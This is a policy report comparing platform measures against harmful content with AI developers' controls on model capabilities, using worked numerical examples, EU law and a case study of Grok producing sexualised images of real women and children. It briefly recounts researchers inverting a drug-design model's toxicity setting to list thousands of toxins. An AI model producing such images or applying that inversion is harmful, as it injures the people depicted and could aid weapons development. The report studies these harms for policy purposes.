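# Controlling how content spreads and controlling what AI models can do: choosing and judging risk mitigations

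## The two families of mitigation

Online platforms and AI developers both try to reduce the harm that people do with their services. Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit carry material that their users make, and they mostly try to control how it spreads by deleting posts, ranking them lower, adding warnings or slowing down sharing. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make general-purpose AI models, which write text, answer questions, produce software and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. They mostly try to control what a model can do and who may use it. Platform staff call this work content moderation or trust and safety, while AI companies more often speak of safeguards.

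In this report, a spread control is a measure that affects how far or how fast existing content travels, and a capability control is one that affects what a model can do or who can make it do so. The terms apply to measures rather than companies, since both kinds can be relevant to the same company. Meta runs Facebook and also trains AI models, while OpenAI's ChatGPT searches the web and must choose which of other people's pages to show.

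### How a platform carries content

When a user uploads a post, the platform's software can scan it and block it before anyone else sees it. If the post gets through, the platform can show it to other users. A recommender system, the software that picks and orders what each person sees, then largely decides its audience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes these systems as the engine of Facebook and YouTube.

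Facebook, for example, demotes problematic posts as part of ranking them. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a lightweight model first selects about 500 of the most relevant posts, and the system also reduces the distribution of problematic content. Other models then predict how much the user will value each post, and the system turns these predictions into a score and sorts the posts by it. Meta's *Ranking and content* explains that one of the predictions is whether a post is problematic and should reach fewer people. This prediction goes into the same calculation as the prediction that someone will like the post. Facebook is stricter about what it recommends. The system described in Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* excludes content that breaks either the Community Standards or a second set of rules, the Recommendation Guidelines. A post can therefore stay on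 Facebook but never be recommended.

Users then pass the item on, and each reshare brings it to a new audience, so speed matters. Byman (2022) points out in *Content Moderation Tools to Stop Extremism* that taking down a terrorist's video of his attack does less good once the video has spread across the internet. In private messaging, the sender picks the recipients, so there is no ranking to adjust. The operator cannot read messages that are encrypted end to end, but it can still limit forwarding.

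These are the main spread controls, with examples mostly from Byman's catalogue:

- Removal deletes an item. In 2010 a dozen or so Facebook employees did this by hand, working from a one-page checklist, for posts that celebrated Hitler or showed naked people, as Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* recounts.
- Deplatforming bans a user or a whole community, for a time or for good. Twitter permanently suspended the US congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene's account in January 2022, after five "strikes" for misinformation about vaccines and other matters.
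- Denial of service cuts a whole site off from the infrastructure it needs. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, dropped the forum 8chan after the El Paso shooting of 2019.
- Quarantine leaves a community in place but makes it hard to stumble upon. Reddit took r/The_Donald out of its search results and put a warning at the entrance.
- Demotion ranks an item lower without deleting it. Facebook does this to clickbait, and a user who kept scrolling would eventually reach the demoted post, as New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* explains.
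- Exclusion from recommendations stops a platform from promoting an item that it still hosts. YouTube decided in 2019 to treat "borderline" videos this way.
- A label attaches a warning or other information to an item. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter have all put warnings on graphic or hateful content.
- Friction adds a step, delay or limit that makes an action slower but still possible. Twitter prompts people to read an article before they retweet it, and it has limited retweets of rule-breaking posts that it kept up for public interest.
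- Geoblocking hides an item in some countries only. Services have used it to block Holocaust denial in Germany, where the law forbids it, and leave the same material up elsewhere.
- Demonetising withholds income from a creator. YouTube stopped payments to the commentator Steven Crowder, who had used his channel to harass LGBTQ creators, and left the content online.

The last of these is only loosely a spread control, because it targets the motive for posting and doesn't restrict how the post spreads.

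### How a model reaches its users

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the developer's computers process an enormous collection of text and adjust these numbers until the model predicts the text well. A second round of training uses examples and human ratings to shape how the model answers people. The weights contain everything the model has learned, including dangerous knowledge, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

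Most of the best-known models stay on servers that the developer controls. Whether users type into a chat window or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), every request and answer passes through the developer's systems. Hosted access therefore creates a chokepoint, a place where one party can see and stop harmful use. The developer can check requests, suspend an account, retrain the model or switch it off.

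An open-weight model has no such place. Anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot see how people use it or recall copies. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, its developer would be in much the same position.

Other companies often stand between the developer and the user. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, expected more and more app makers to add their own precautions to the developer's, as Snapchat did for its My AI chatbot.

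The capability controls follow the same path from training to release:

- Refusal training makes a model decline certain requests while the underlying knowledge stays in its weights. OpenAI had human moderators train ChatGPT not to produce hateful language, as Gahntz describes.
- Knowledge removal keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, or suppresses it afterwards by "unlearning". OpenAI filtered some hazardous biological and chemical material out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models that it released in August 2025.
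- A safeguard classifier is a separate model that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model and blocks or flags it. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of hazards and marks a text as safe or unsafe, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works from a written policy and explains its decision. Neumann (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, discusses both as tools for moderating posts, so this device already serves the two families at once.
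- Use rules forbid certain purposes and threaten the account of anyone who pursues them. OpenAI's policy allows it to suspend users who generate malware or fraud.
- Tiered access gives different users different capabilities according to how well someone has vetted them. In June 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers whom the US government had approved, as O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported.
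- Weight protection secures the file against theft. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, though the article does not specify how much of that work concerned the weights.
- Withheld release keeps a finished model from the public. On 30 September 2026 Google announced that it would do so for the time being with Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).
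- Withdrawal takes a hosted model offline after launch. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after it had unveiled them.

People inside the companies now disagree about whether some models should never be released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who see the gap between AI power and human control widening. According to Business Today, Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

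### Before the item or after it

Spread controls apply to content that already exists, such as a post. The operator can usually look at the post, consider its context, act, and reverse the decision if it was wrong. Capability controls are set before any particular harmful item exists, so the developer has to judge a whole class of requests in advance. A bad judgement affects everyone who makes a request in that class, including people with a good reason.

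Appel (2024) makes a similar distinction in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*. Social media companies tend to moderate content after it has reached the platform, whereas generative AI companies tend to moderate it before the user sees anything. She adds that users notice less of the moderation in generative AI. A missing post or a banned account is fairly easy to see, but a model may avoid a subject without giving a reason, and the user may never learn that a rule was applied. The two also differ in reach. A platform connects its users to one another, while a chatbot usually answers one person at a time, so the developer has no wider audience to limit. If the user posts the answer on a platform, it can reach more people, but moderating it is then up to another company.

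Some mitigations have features of both families. A platform that blocks a video at upload acts before anyone has watched it, while a safeguard classifier that stops an answer acts on text that already exists, if only briefly and for one reader. GPT-4chan is an odder case. A YouTuber trained this language model on posts from the far-right forum 4chan and uploaded it in June 2022 to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face blocked downloads of the model but left its page and the discussion about it in place. A platform might treat an offensive post the same way, but here the effect was to limit who could obtain a capability. Gahntz recounts that accusations of censorship followed, as they would have on a social network.

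### Who decides, and what each can change

On a platform, a risk officer or head of trust and safety chooses the mitigations. That person can change the rules, the ranking, the warnings, the share button and the number of human reviewers, but can't control what people make with tools elsewhere. Byman notes that strictness can also lose a platform money, because penalties against popular users can reduce engagement.

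A model provider can change the product more deeply and has to decide sooner. It controls the training data, refusals, classifiers, access and timing of release, but it loses control of nearly all of these once it publishes the weights. A company that builds an app on someone else's hosted model has fewer options. It can add filters, restrict its own users or switch supplier.

Auditors and regulators mostly work by getting other organisations to make changes. Two EU laws provide much of the legal framework. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs services that carry other people's content, and its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require those services to assess and mitigate the systemic risks they create, for instance to minors, elections or public security. The AI Act governs AI systems and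 the general-purpose models they are built on. Providers of these models must meet documentation and transparency requirements, among others. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, and they can use a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 to show that they comply.

Under the DSA, an outside auditor examines each of the largest services every year, vetted researchers can obtain data, and fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Governments can also restrict a model more directly. Anthropic withdrew the two models in June 2026 after a US directive barred foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request but objected to making such a process the long-term default.

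Both EU laws now apply to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine, with the extra duties due by January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that the 159.1 million people who use its search function are only some of its EU users, and that the chat window does not necessarily search the web. It is unsettled whether the designation covers ordinary chat. Snapchat's designation covered its social network but not its messaging. However, the DSA also requires a service to assess its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that chat is one. OpenAI's lawyers now have to deal with two sets of duties that "do not map neatly" onto each other, according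 to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*.

### The proposal to learn from content moderation

Well before that designation, people who had run or studied platforms were urging AI companies to learn from the platforms' experience. Some had moved into AI work themselves. Dave Willner, who drafted Facebook's community standards, later worked on trust and safety policy for OpenAI. Another veteran, forumai, in *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, compared AI safety work at Meta to racing through fifteen years of moderation decisions. Researchers have also applied the vocabulary of platforms to AI. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the "content moderation policies" of 14 generative AI tools.

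These writers mainly expected the arrangements around the measures, such as transparency and oversight, to carry over from social media to AI. Gahntz wanted AI companies to consider publishing how often they reject prompts and why, and to open their systems to outside research. Appel recommended researcher access, audits, oversight boards and more choice for users. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, saw gaps in rules and redress. They contrasted Meta's roughly 80 pages of community standards with its AI use policy of just over three pages, and argued that users should be able to object to a chatbot's output and reach a human in severe cases. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, so they have a stake in the outside oversight they praise. Vykhrest (2025), who had worked on safety at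 TikTok, emphasised organisation in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, calling for mixed teams of engineers and subject experts, safety work from the design stage onwards, and a say for the people whom a product might harm.

None of them says much about an AI counterpart to demotion or to a limit on resharing. They argue from experience and analogy, and the analogy is closest where a model's output resembles a post. Appel holds that, for regulation, the differences between generative AI and social media are mostly "differences in degree", but her subject is content moderation, and her main cases are political bias, the wellbeing of young people and elections. Her claim is harder to accept for a model that finds flaws in software, where the damage may involve no text that a moderator could review. Vykhrest concedes much of this, writing that social media amplified what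 users made, while frontier AI systems "generate, decide and act".

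## Decide whether the harm comes from spread or from capability

The damage from a false rumour about polling hours grows with the number of voters who read it, whereas instructions for making a pathogen can do harm if they reach just one reader with a laboratory. Anyone choosing between spread controls and capability controls should therefore work out how the particular harm happens and which step someone could stop.

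### Follow the harm through its stages

Research on propaganda offers a way to do this. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, looked at how language models might help with influence operations, which are covert or deceptive attempts to sway an audience. They worked at OpenAI, Georgetown University and the Stanford Internet Observatory, and drew on a workshop of 30 specialists. In their account a propagandist needs four things, and each gives someone a chance to intervene:

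1. Model construction. Somebody has to build a model that writes realistic text. Developers could make its output easier to detect, and governments could control access to the hardware.
2. Model access. The propagandist has to use that model, build another or steal one. Providers could tighten their usage rules or adopt new norms about release.
3. Dissemination. The text has to reach people. Platforms could demand proof that a real person is behind each account, or work with AI companies to identify AI-written posts.
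4. Belief formation. The text has to affect the people who read it. Institutions could teach media literacy.

Measures on construction and access are capability controls, and measures on dissemination are spread controls. Measures on belief are harder to classify, because a warning label, for example, can leave a post in place and change only how readers interpret it.

Goldstein and colleagues judge each measure by whether engineers could build it, whether the relevant institutions would adopt it, what damage it might do and how far it would reduce the threat. Finding and deleting all AI-written text on the internet would end the problem, but nobody can do it. Warning people about such text is easy but achieves much less. They found no single measure that would be enough.

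Their stages fit propaganda better than poisoning, which requires ingredients and equipment rather than an audience. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses a more general sequence called the Misuse Chain. A person obtains the necessary capabilities and carries out the misuse, the misuse causes harm, and others respond, for example by prosecuting. The capabilities include things unrelated to AI, such as chemicals or authentic-looking social media accounts. This widens the choice of measures, because a supplier who checks orders may stop a poisoner whom no AI company noticed.

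A practical procedure follows from the two accounts:

1. Describe the harm as something that happens to particular people. "Disinformation" is too vague. "Voters in one city stay at home because they think the polls have closed" is specific enough to work with.
2. List what has to happen first, from the existence of the model to the last human act, and note who could see and stop each step.
3. Imagine that the output never leaves the screen of the person who asked for it. If the harm disappears, it comes from spread. If it remains, it comes from capability. Often part of it remains, and then the two parts need separate treatment.
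4. Put rough numbers on the harm and match each available measure to the number it changes.
5. Estimate what the measure takes away from people who meant no harm.

### Put rough numbers on it

Two simple formulas are enough for the fourth step:

Spread harm = items × views per item × harm per view

Capability harm = attempts × added chance of success × severity

An item is a post, image or video. An attempt is one person's serious effort to do the harmful thing, however many questions they ask the model. The added chance of success is how much the model raises that person's probability of succeeding above what it would be with their other tools and sources. It is marginal risk expressed as a probability. The numbers in the next three cases are invented for illustration.

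In the election example, suppose 200 posts claim that a city's polling stations close two hours early, and they average 5,000 views each, for a total of one million. If one viewer in 10,000 stays at home as a result, the rumour prevents 100 votes. Views are rarely spread evenly, so suppose ten of the posts get 900,000 views and the other 190 share the rest. Demoting those ten so that they lose four-fifths of their views saves 72 votes. A label that makes readers of all the posts half as likely to act on the claim saves 50. An AI model that refuses to write the rumour, and so prevents 100 of the small posts, saves about five.

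A sexual deepfake, a realistic fake made from someone's likeness, needs an extra term for the harm it does just by existing. Suppose a man makes 20 such images of a colleague and posts them to a forum, and each image does 10 units of harm by existing and half a unit per view. At 100 views per image, the total is 20 × (10 + 50), or 1,200 units. Demotion that removes 90% of the views cuts the total to 300, and an image tool that refuses 18 of his 20 requests cuts it to 120. If the forum deletes each image only after 80 of its 100 views, 1,000 units remain. Harm per view also varies widely. Being seen by thirty people at her workplace may matter more to her than being seen by 10,000 strangers, so a platform that waits for an image to go viral will miss some of the worst cases.

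For the biological weapon, suppose 50 people a year seriously try to make one. A model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, and a success kills 100,000 people. The model adds 50 × 0.0002 × 100,000, or 1,000 expected deaths a year, and this figure doesn't depend on the number of views. Safeguards that reduce the added chance to 0.5 in 10,000 cut that to 250. Vetting that turns away half of the 50 people cuts it to 500, and so do vaccine stocks that halve the death toll.

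The figure of 1,000 deaths a year is an average. In about 99 years out of 100 the model makes no difference, and in the remaining one 100,000 people die. A platform that underrates a rumour can see its mistake in the view counts within hours, but a developer could run a useless safeguard for decades without an attack exposing the fault. The added chance is also very hard to estimate, and if the estimate is ten times too high or too low, so is the result.

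| Measure | Factor it changes | Election rumour | Sexual deepfake | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Views still to come | Works if early | Works in part | Too late once the user has the answer |
| Demotion | Views per item | Works well | Works in feeds, not in private messages | No effect |
| Label | Harm per view | Helps if readers trust it | Little effect, since viewers still see the image | No effect |
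| Refusal training | Items, or added chance of success | Little effect, since anyone can write the rumour | Works if other tools also refuse | Works if users cannot get round it |
| Knowledge removal | Items, or added chance of success | Little effect, since the rumour needs no expertise | Makes the model worse at sexual images | Works if the knowledge is hard to find elsewhere |
| Tiered access | Attempts | Little effect | Deters some users | Keeps out people who fail the vetting |
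| Screening orders for materials | Chance of success, with or without AI | Not relevant | Not relevant | Works whichever model the person used |

### Count what the restriction costs other users

Most of these measures also get in the way of people with good reasons. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and they suggest judging an intervention by the product of two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm of the misuses divided by the total value of the legitimate uses. The Targetedness Ratio has two parts:

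(share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the uses caught)

One sentence in the paper inverts this ratio, but the equation and the later discussion both use the version given here. If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents is greater than the benefit it destroys, not counting the cost of running it.

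Whether a filter does more good than harm can depend on its precision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and a million legitimate ones, and each harmful request does 100 times as much damage as a legitimate one does good. The Value Ratio is then 0.1. A filter that stops 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the legitimate ones has a Targetedness Ratio of 90, so the product of the two ratios is 9. A cruder filter that stops 60% of the harmful requests and 10% of the legitimate ones has a Targetedness Ratio of 6 and a product of 0.6, so it does more harm than good even though it stops most of the misuse.

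Anderljung and Hazell expect restrictions on capabilities to generally do worse than measures taken later, because the developer knows less about the context. A question about breaking into a network may come from a criminal or a security professional. Restrictions can also keep academics from examining a model for faults. Anderljung and Hazell therefore generally prefer to reduce or respond to the harm itself, much as the police mostly investigate crimes instead of preventing people from acquiring the means.

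They think a restriction on capabilities is more likely to be warranted when later measures work badly, when the harm is very large, or when the restriction can be designed so that it hardly affects legitimate use. Nuclear weapons are their example of the first condition, because defending against them is so difficult that states try to stop others from getting them. Their example of the second is DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from people in photographs. Its misuses outweighed its uses, so even a restriction that made the app useless would have been a gain. For the third, they point to hosted access, which lets the developer judge a pattern of behaviour instead of a single request.

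Anderljung and Hazell's toxin example shows how these conditions combine. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs, and reversed the setting that penalised toxicity. In a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell would offer such models only through an API, with a toxicity limit and an approval process for researchers who need to exceed it. They add that checks by the companies that synthesise chemicals probably matter even more.

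They are more doubtful about filters for harmful images. A filter may block the phrase "breast stroke" but allow a request for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. They expect such filters to block many more innocent requests than harmful ones, and prefer invisible watermarks that would help platforms recognise AI images. Their evidence dates from 2023 and concerns prompt filters for violent and sexual images in general, so it shouldn't settle the matter for newer systems or for narrower restrictions. Undressing a real person in a photograph is a much narrower function, closer to DeepNude, and other users lose little if it is blocked.

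### Ask whether distribution is the bottleneck

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that distribution, not generation, limits disinformation, because falsehoods were already easy to write but hard to get an audience to see and believe. If they are right, a language model that refuses to write propaganda does little to limit disinformation. The invented election rumour fits this argument, because ten posts get nine-tenths of the views.

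Goldstein and colleagues partly support this view. They stress that influence operations can succeed without AI, and they suspect that better models may add little if posting many short messages already works. But they also expect cheap generation to weaken controls on distribution. Investigators often uncover a campaign because its accounts repeatedly post the same text, and a model can word every post differently. A chatbot can also try to persuade people one at a time, in conversations that don't need to spread through a feed. These forecasts date from January 2023, and Goldstein and colleagues called their task "inherently speculative".

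Other harms are complete, or nearly so, once the output exists. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues this for deepfakes, saying that the harm occurs when a system creates the image and, potentially, when someone distributes it. The argument is hard to dispute for sexual images of children. It fits weapons less well, since MegaSyn's list of toxins hurt nobody and someone would still have had to make one of them to cause harm.

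The two views mostly concern different harms. A platform can still act after someone has written a rumour, because the rumour has to pass through its feed. After someone has learned from a model how to make a toxin, the remaining steps may take place in a private laboratory, where neither the developer nor a platform can see them. Restricting capability is most useful when nobody can block the later steps, or when much of the harm has already happened by the time anyone can.

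### Test the procedure on Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X at the time. Users can ask Grok's public account on X questions or send it pictures to alter, and it posts the results there publicly. In late December 2025, a new edit button made it easy to alter photographs of real people. Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, which relays an AFP report, dates the button to just before Christmas, while The Independent gives 29 December. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest surged.

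The best counts come from the New York Times. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. They ran 525,000 of these images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They cautiously estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

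The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, produced a higher estimate of about three million sexualised images. It classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and scaled that share up to 4.6 million images. CCDH included men and children and counted underwear and swimwear as revealing clothing, so its total does not measure how many images were illegal or made without consent. Its estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 pictures in the sample, and sampling error alone could change it by about a fifth in either direction.

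Other researchers used different measures. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined over 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. TechSpot reported that Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, put the sexualised share at 85%. The percentages differ too much to average, but they all suggest that making sexualised images was a very common use of the function.

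X first responded by enforcing its content rules. A spokesperson told reporters that the company removed illegal material and permanently suspended accounts, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make such material would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This could reduce later views and deter some users, but Grok would still generate the material when asked.

On 8 January (some outlets say the 9th), X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. The paywall reduced attempts, but Futurism pointed out that subscribers could still undress people in images and that the Grok website still made such images for free.

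On 14 January X announced a block on using the account to edit images of real people in revealing clothing. According to DW, the block covered all users, including subscribers, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* shows that it applied in every country. X also geoblocked the generation of such images where they are illegal, and promised to remove posts showing non-consensual nudity or child sexual abuse. The next day The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the block wasn't working yet.

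By 22 January Grok was ignoring most requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* had already reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, found people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. In June, Wired journalists found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

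X had therefore reduced the number of images on one account and the audience for them, but left much of the capability in place elsewhere. How much harm this prevented is uncertain, because the estimates by the New York Times and CCDH cover only images that Grok posted publicly on X and don't measure how many users moved to the app.

Just Security's article argues that rules about content could not have solved the problem. Moderators can delete posts and punish users only after an image appears, and the system can produce another on request. The article adds that a geoblock depends on the user's location, even though the person harmed is the one in the picture. Someone abroad can make a deepfake of a woman in Britain, and it can circulate there within minutes. Users can also disguise their location with a virtual private network.

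The objection to the geoblock is convincing, but the article leaves out the worldwide block that X announced on the same day. That block was a capability control, and its main weakness was covering only one way of reaching Grok. The article also gives too little weight to spread. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, told the New York Times that earlier nudifying tools had never had Grok's distribution or ease of use. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Keeping Grok's answers private would have spared many women the public exposure, but the images would still have existed. Blocking this one function in the account, app and website would have dealt with both parts of the harm, with little effect on other users. However, X would have had to define the function more carefully, as the leotards show.

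### Follow the case into the DSA

The Commission had sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, three months before the surge, according to IT-Online. It opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), these examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok's functions into its service, including illegal content and gender-based violence. They also examine whether X sent the Commission a separate risk assessment before it launched functions with a critical effect on those risks. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists the provisions at stake as Articles 34(1), 34(2), 35(1) and 42(2). Also on 26 January, the Commission extended its 2023 investigation to X's new recommender system,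 which is based on Grok too, so it is now examining Grok both as an image generator and as a recommender.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its dissemination a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or one of its "related systems", the phrase at the centre of the dispute about ChatGPT, and that X had to assess it in either case. The duty to report before a launch is important here because a company can add a risky function between annual reports.

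On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still described the investigation's outcome as pending. X's €120 million fine in December 2025 was for other breaches, namely misleading paid checkmarks, poor advertising transparency and restricted data access for researchers. The remedies that the Commission accepted in July 2026 also belong to that older case, as Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) explains. The EU's ban on AI nudification systems took effect on 2 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another ban more than it needed to enforce its existing law.

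## Choose between removing, demoting and labelling a post

If a harm comes mainly from spread, a platform still has to choose between removing, demoting and labelling each post. Facebook has grouped its measures this way since 2016, calling the approach "remove, reduce, inform". Its own statements and leaked documents show in some detail how it chooses.

### Facebook's three responses

*The Three-Part Recipe for Cleaning up Your News Feed* (Lyons, 2018), written by a Facebook product manager, describes the company's three approaches. Facebook removes whatever breaks its Community Standards or advertising rules, including hate speech, fake accounts and terrorist content. It reduces the spread of posts that break no rule but that users say they don't want, such as clickbait. It informs people by adding context, so that they can decide whether to read, trust or share a post. Facebook can also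 combine reducing and informing, as Lyons says it does with sensational posts. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Rosen and Lyons, 2019) adds that the strategy applies all year, not just during elections.

Facebook's *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019) describes the "reduce" part as largely a matter of ranking. Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* lists slow-loading websites and copied comments alongside misinformation and posts by people who repeatedly break the rules. Many of these are only annoyances, so an auditor learns little from the number of categories a platform demotes.

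Mark Zuckerberg explained in a note of 15 November 2018 why Facebook demotes borderline posts, which come close to breaking a rule (the text is in an e-mail in the Dutch health ministry's files, VWS 2020). He wrote that Facebook's research found that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking a rule, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. This held for nearly every category, from revealing photographs to offensive remarks that fell short of hate speech. A ranking system that rewards engagement will therefore promote such posts and encourage people to make more of them.

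Zuckerberg argued that moving the line to delete more posts would leave the incentive to be provocative in place, because the posts just inside the new line would then attract the most engagement. He preferred to train classifiers to recognise borderline posts and cut their distribution more steeply as they approached the line, so that creators would lose reach by being provocative. The argument is plausible, but it relies on internal research that outsiders can't check from the note.

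Mistakes are another reason to be cautious about deleting posts. Zuckerberg admitted that, for some types of content, reviewers were wrong in more than one case in ten. They reviewed over two million items a day, so a one-in-ten error rate across all of them would have meant over 200,000 wrong decisions daily. Deleting a post by mistake hides it from everyone until someone restores it, whereas some readers can still see a demoted post. Demotion therefore suits posts whose classification is doubtful, unless a single view can do serious harm, as when someone's home address is posted with a threat.

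### How a demotion changes a post's position

Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, explain how Facebook combines its predictions about a post into a score. The predictions that a user will like, comment on or share it can disagree, so the system gives more weight to the actions that people describe in surveys as meaningful. In simplified form:

Score = (a × chance of a like + b × chance of a comment + c × chance of a share + …) × demotion factor

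The letters are weights that the company chooses, and the demotion factor is 1 for an ordinary post. Documents that leaked in 2021 show that Facebook could use such a factor to halve the score of a post that its systems classified as bad (Nieman Lab, 2021). The strength of a demotion can now depend on how confident the classifier is and how often the author has broken the rules before, according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*.

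An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a false rumour. Suppose 1,000 people each have the same six posts waiting in their feeds. The rumour scores 600 and the others score 480, 400, 320, 250 and 200. Some people stop scrolling early, so 900 see the first post, 750 the second, 600 the third, 480 the fourth, 380 the fifth and 300 the sixth. The platform sets the factor at 1 − 0.8p, where p is the classifier's estimated probability that the post is false. The factor is 0.76 when p = 0.3 and 0.28 when p = 0.9. The table also includes a fixed factor of 0.5.

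| Measure | Rumour's score | Position | Expected views | Change in views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 600 | 1 | 900 | None |
| Demotion by 0.76 | 456 | 2 | 750 | −17% |
| Demotion by 0.5 | 300 | 4 | 480 | −47% |
| Demotion by 0.28 | 168 | 6 | 300 | −67% |
| Label | 600 | 1 | 900 | None, but each view may do less harm |
| Removal | None | None | 0 | −100% |

How far a demotion moves the rumour down depends on the other posts in the feed. In a feed with only one other post, even the harshest of these demotions would move it down just one place.

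Demotion reduces views more when it also applies to reshared copies. Giglietto and Marino (2026), in *Beyond the share button*, studied 130,448 widely circulated links on Facebook and found that sharing reliably predicted viewing. Suppose every 100 views of the rumour lead to 40 more through reshares, and those views lead to more at the same rate. The original 900 views then grow to 1,500. If the platform halves only the first post's score, the total falls to 800, which is the same 47% reduction. If it demotes every copy too, cutting each one's views by 47%, the total falls to about 610, a reduction of 59%. To get the larger reduction, the platform needs to recognise copies as well as the original.

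Halving a post's score can also fail to reduce its spread at all. Facebook's average post scored a few hundred points, but some scored a billion or more, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Half a billion points is still enough to keep a post at the top of the feed. Nieman Lab quotes an employee who called it a "scary thought" that demotions of civic content weren't working. Anyone checking a demotion should therefore measure how many views it removed, since the size of the factor may mean very little.

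Facebook could also change the ranking by altering its weights, which didn't require judging whether any particular post was false. For about three years it counted an emoji reaction such as "angry" five times as heavily as a like. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. When Facebook eventually cut the weight of "angry" to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on the site didn't change.

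### What feed experiments found

Meta and outside academics collaborated on the best-known experiments, which took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of users to feeds that showed the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual algorithm. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, all of whom had consented (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

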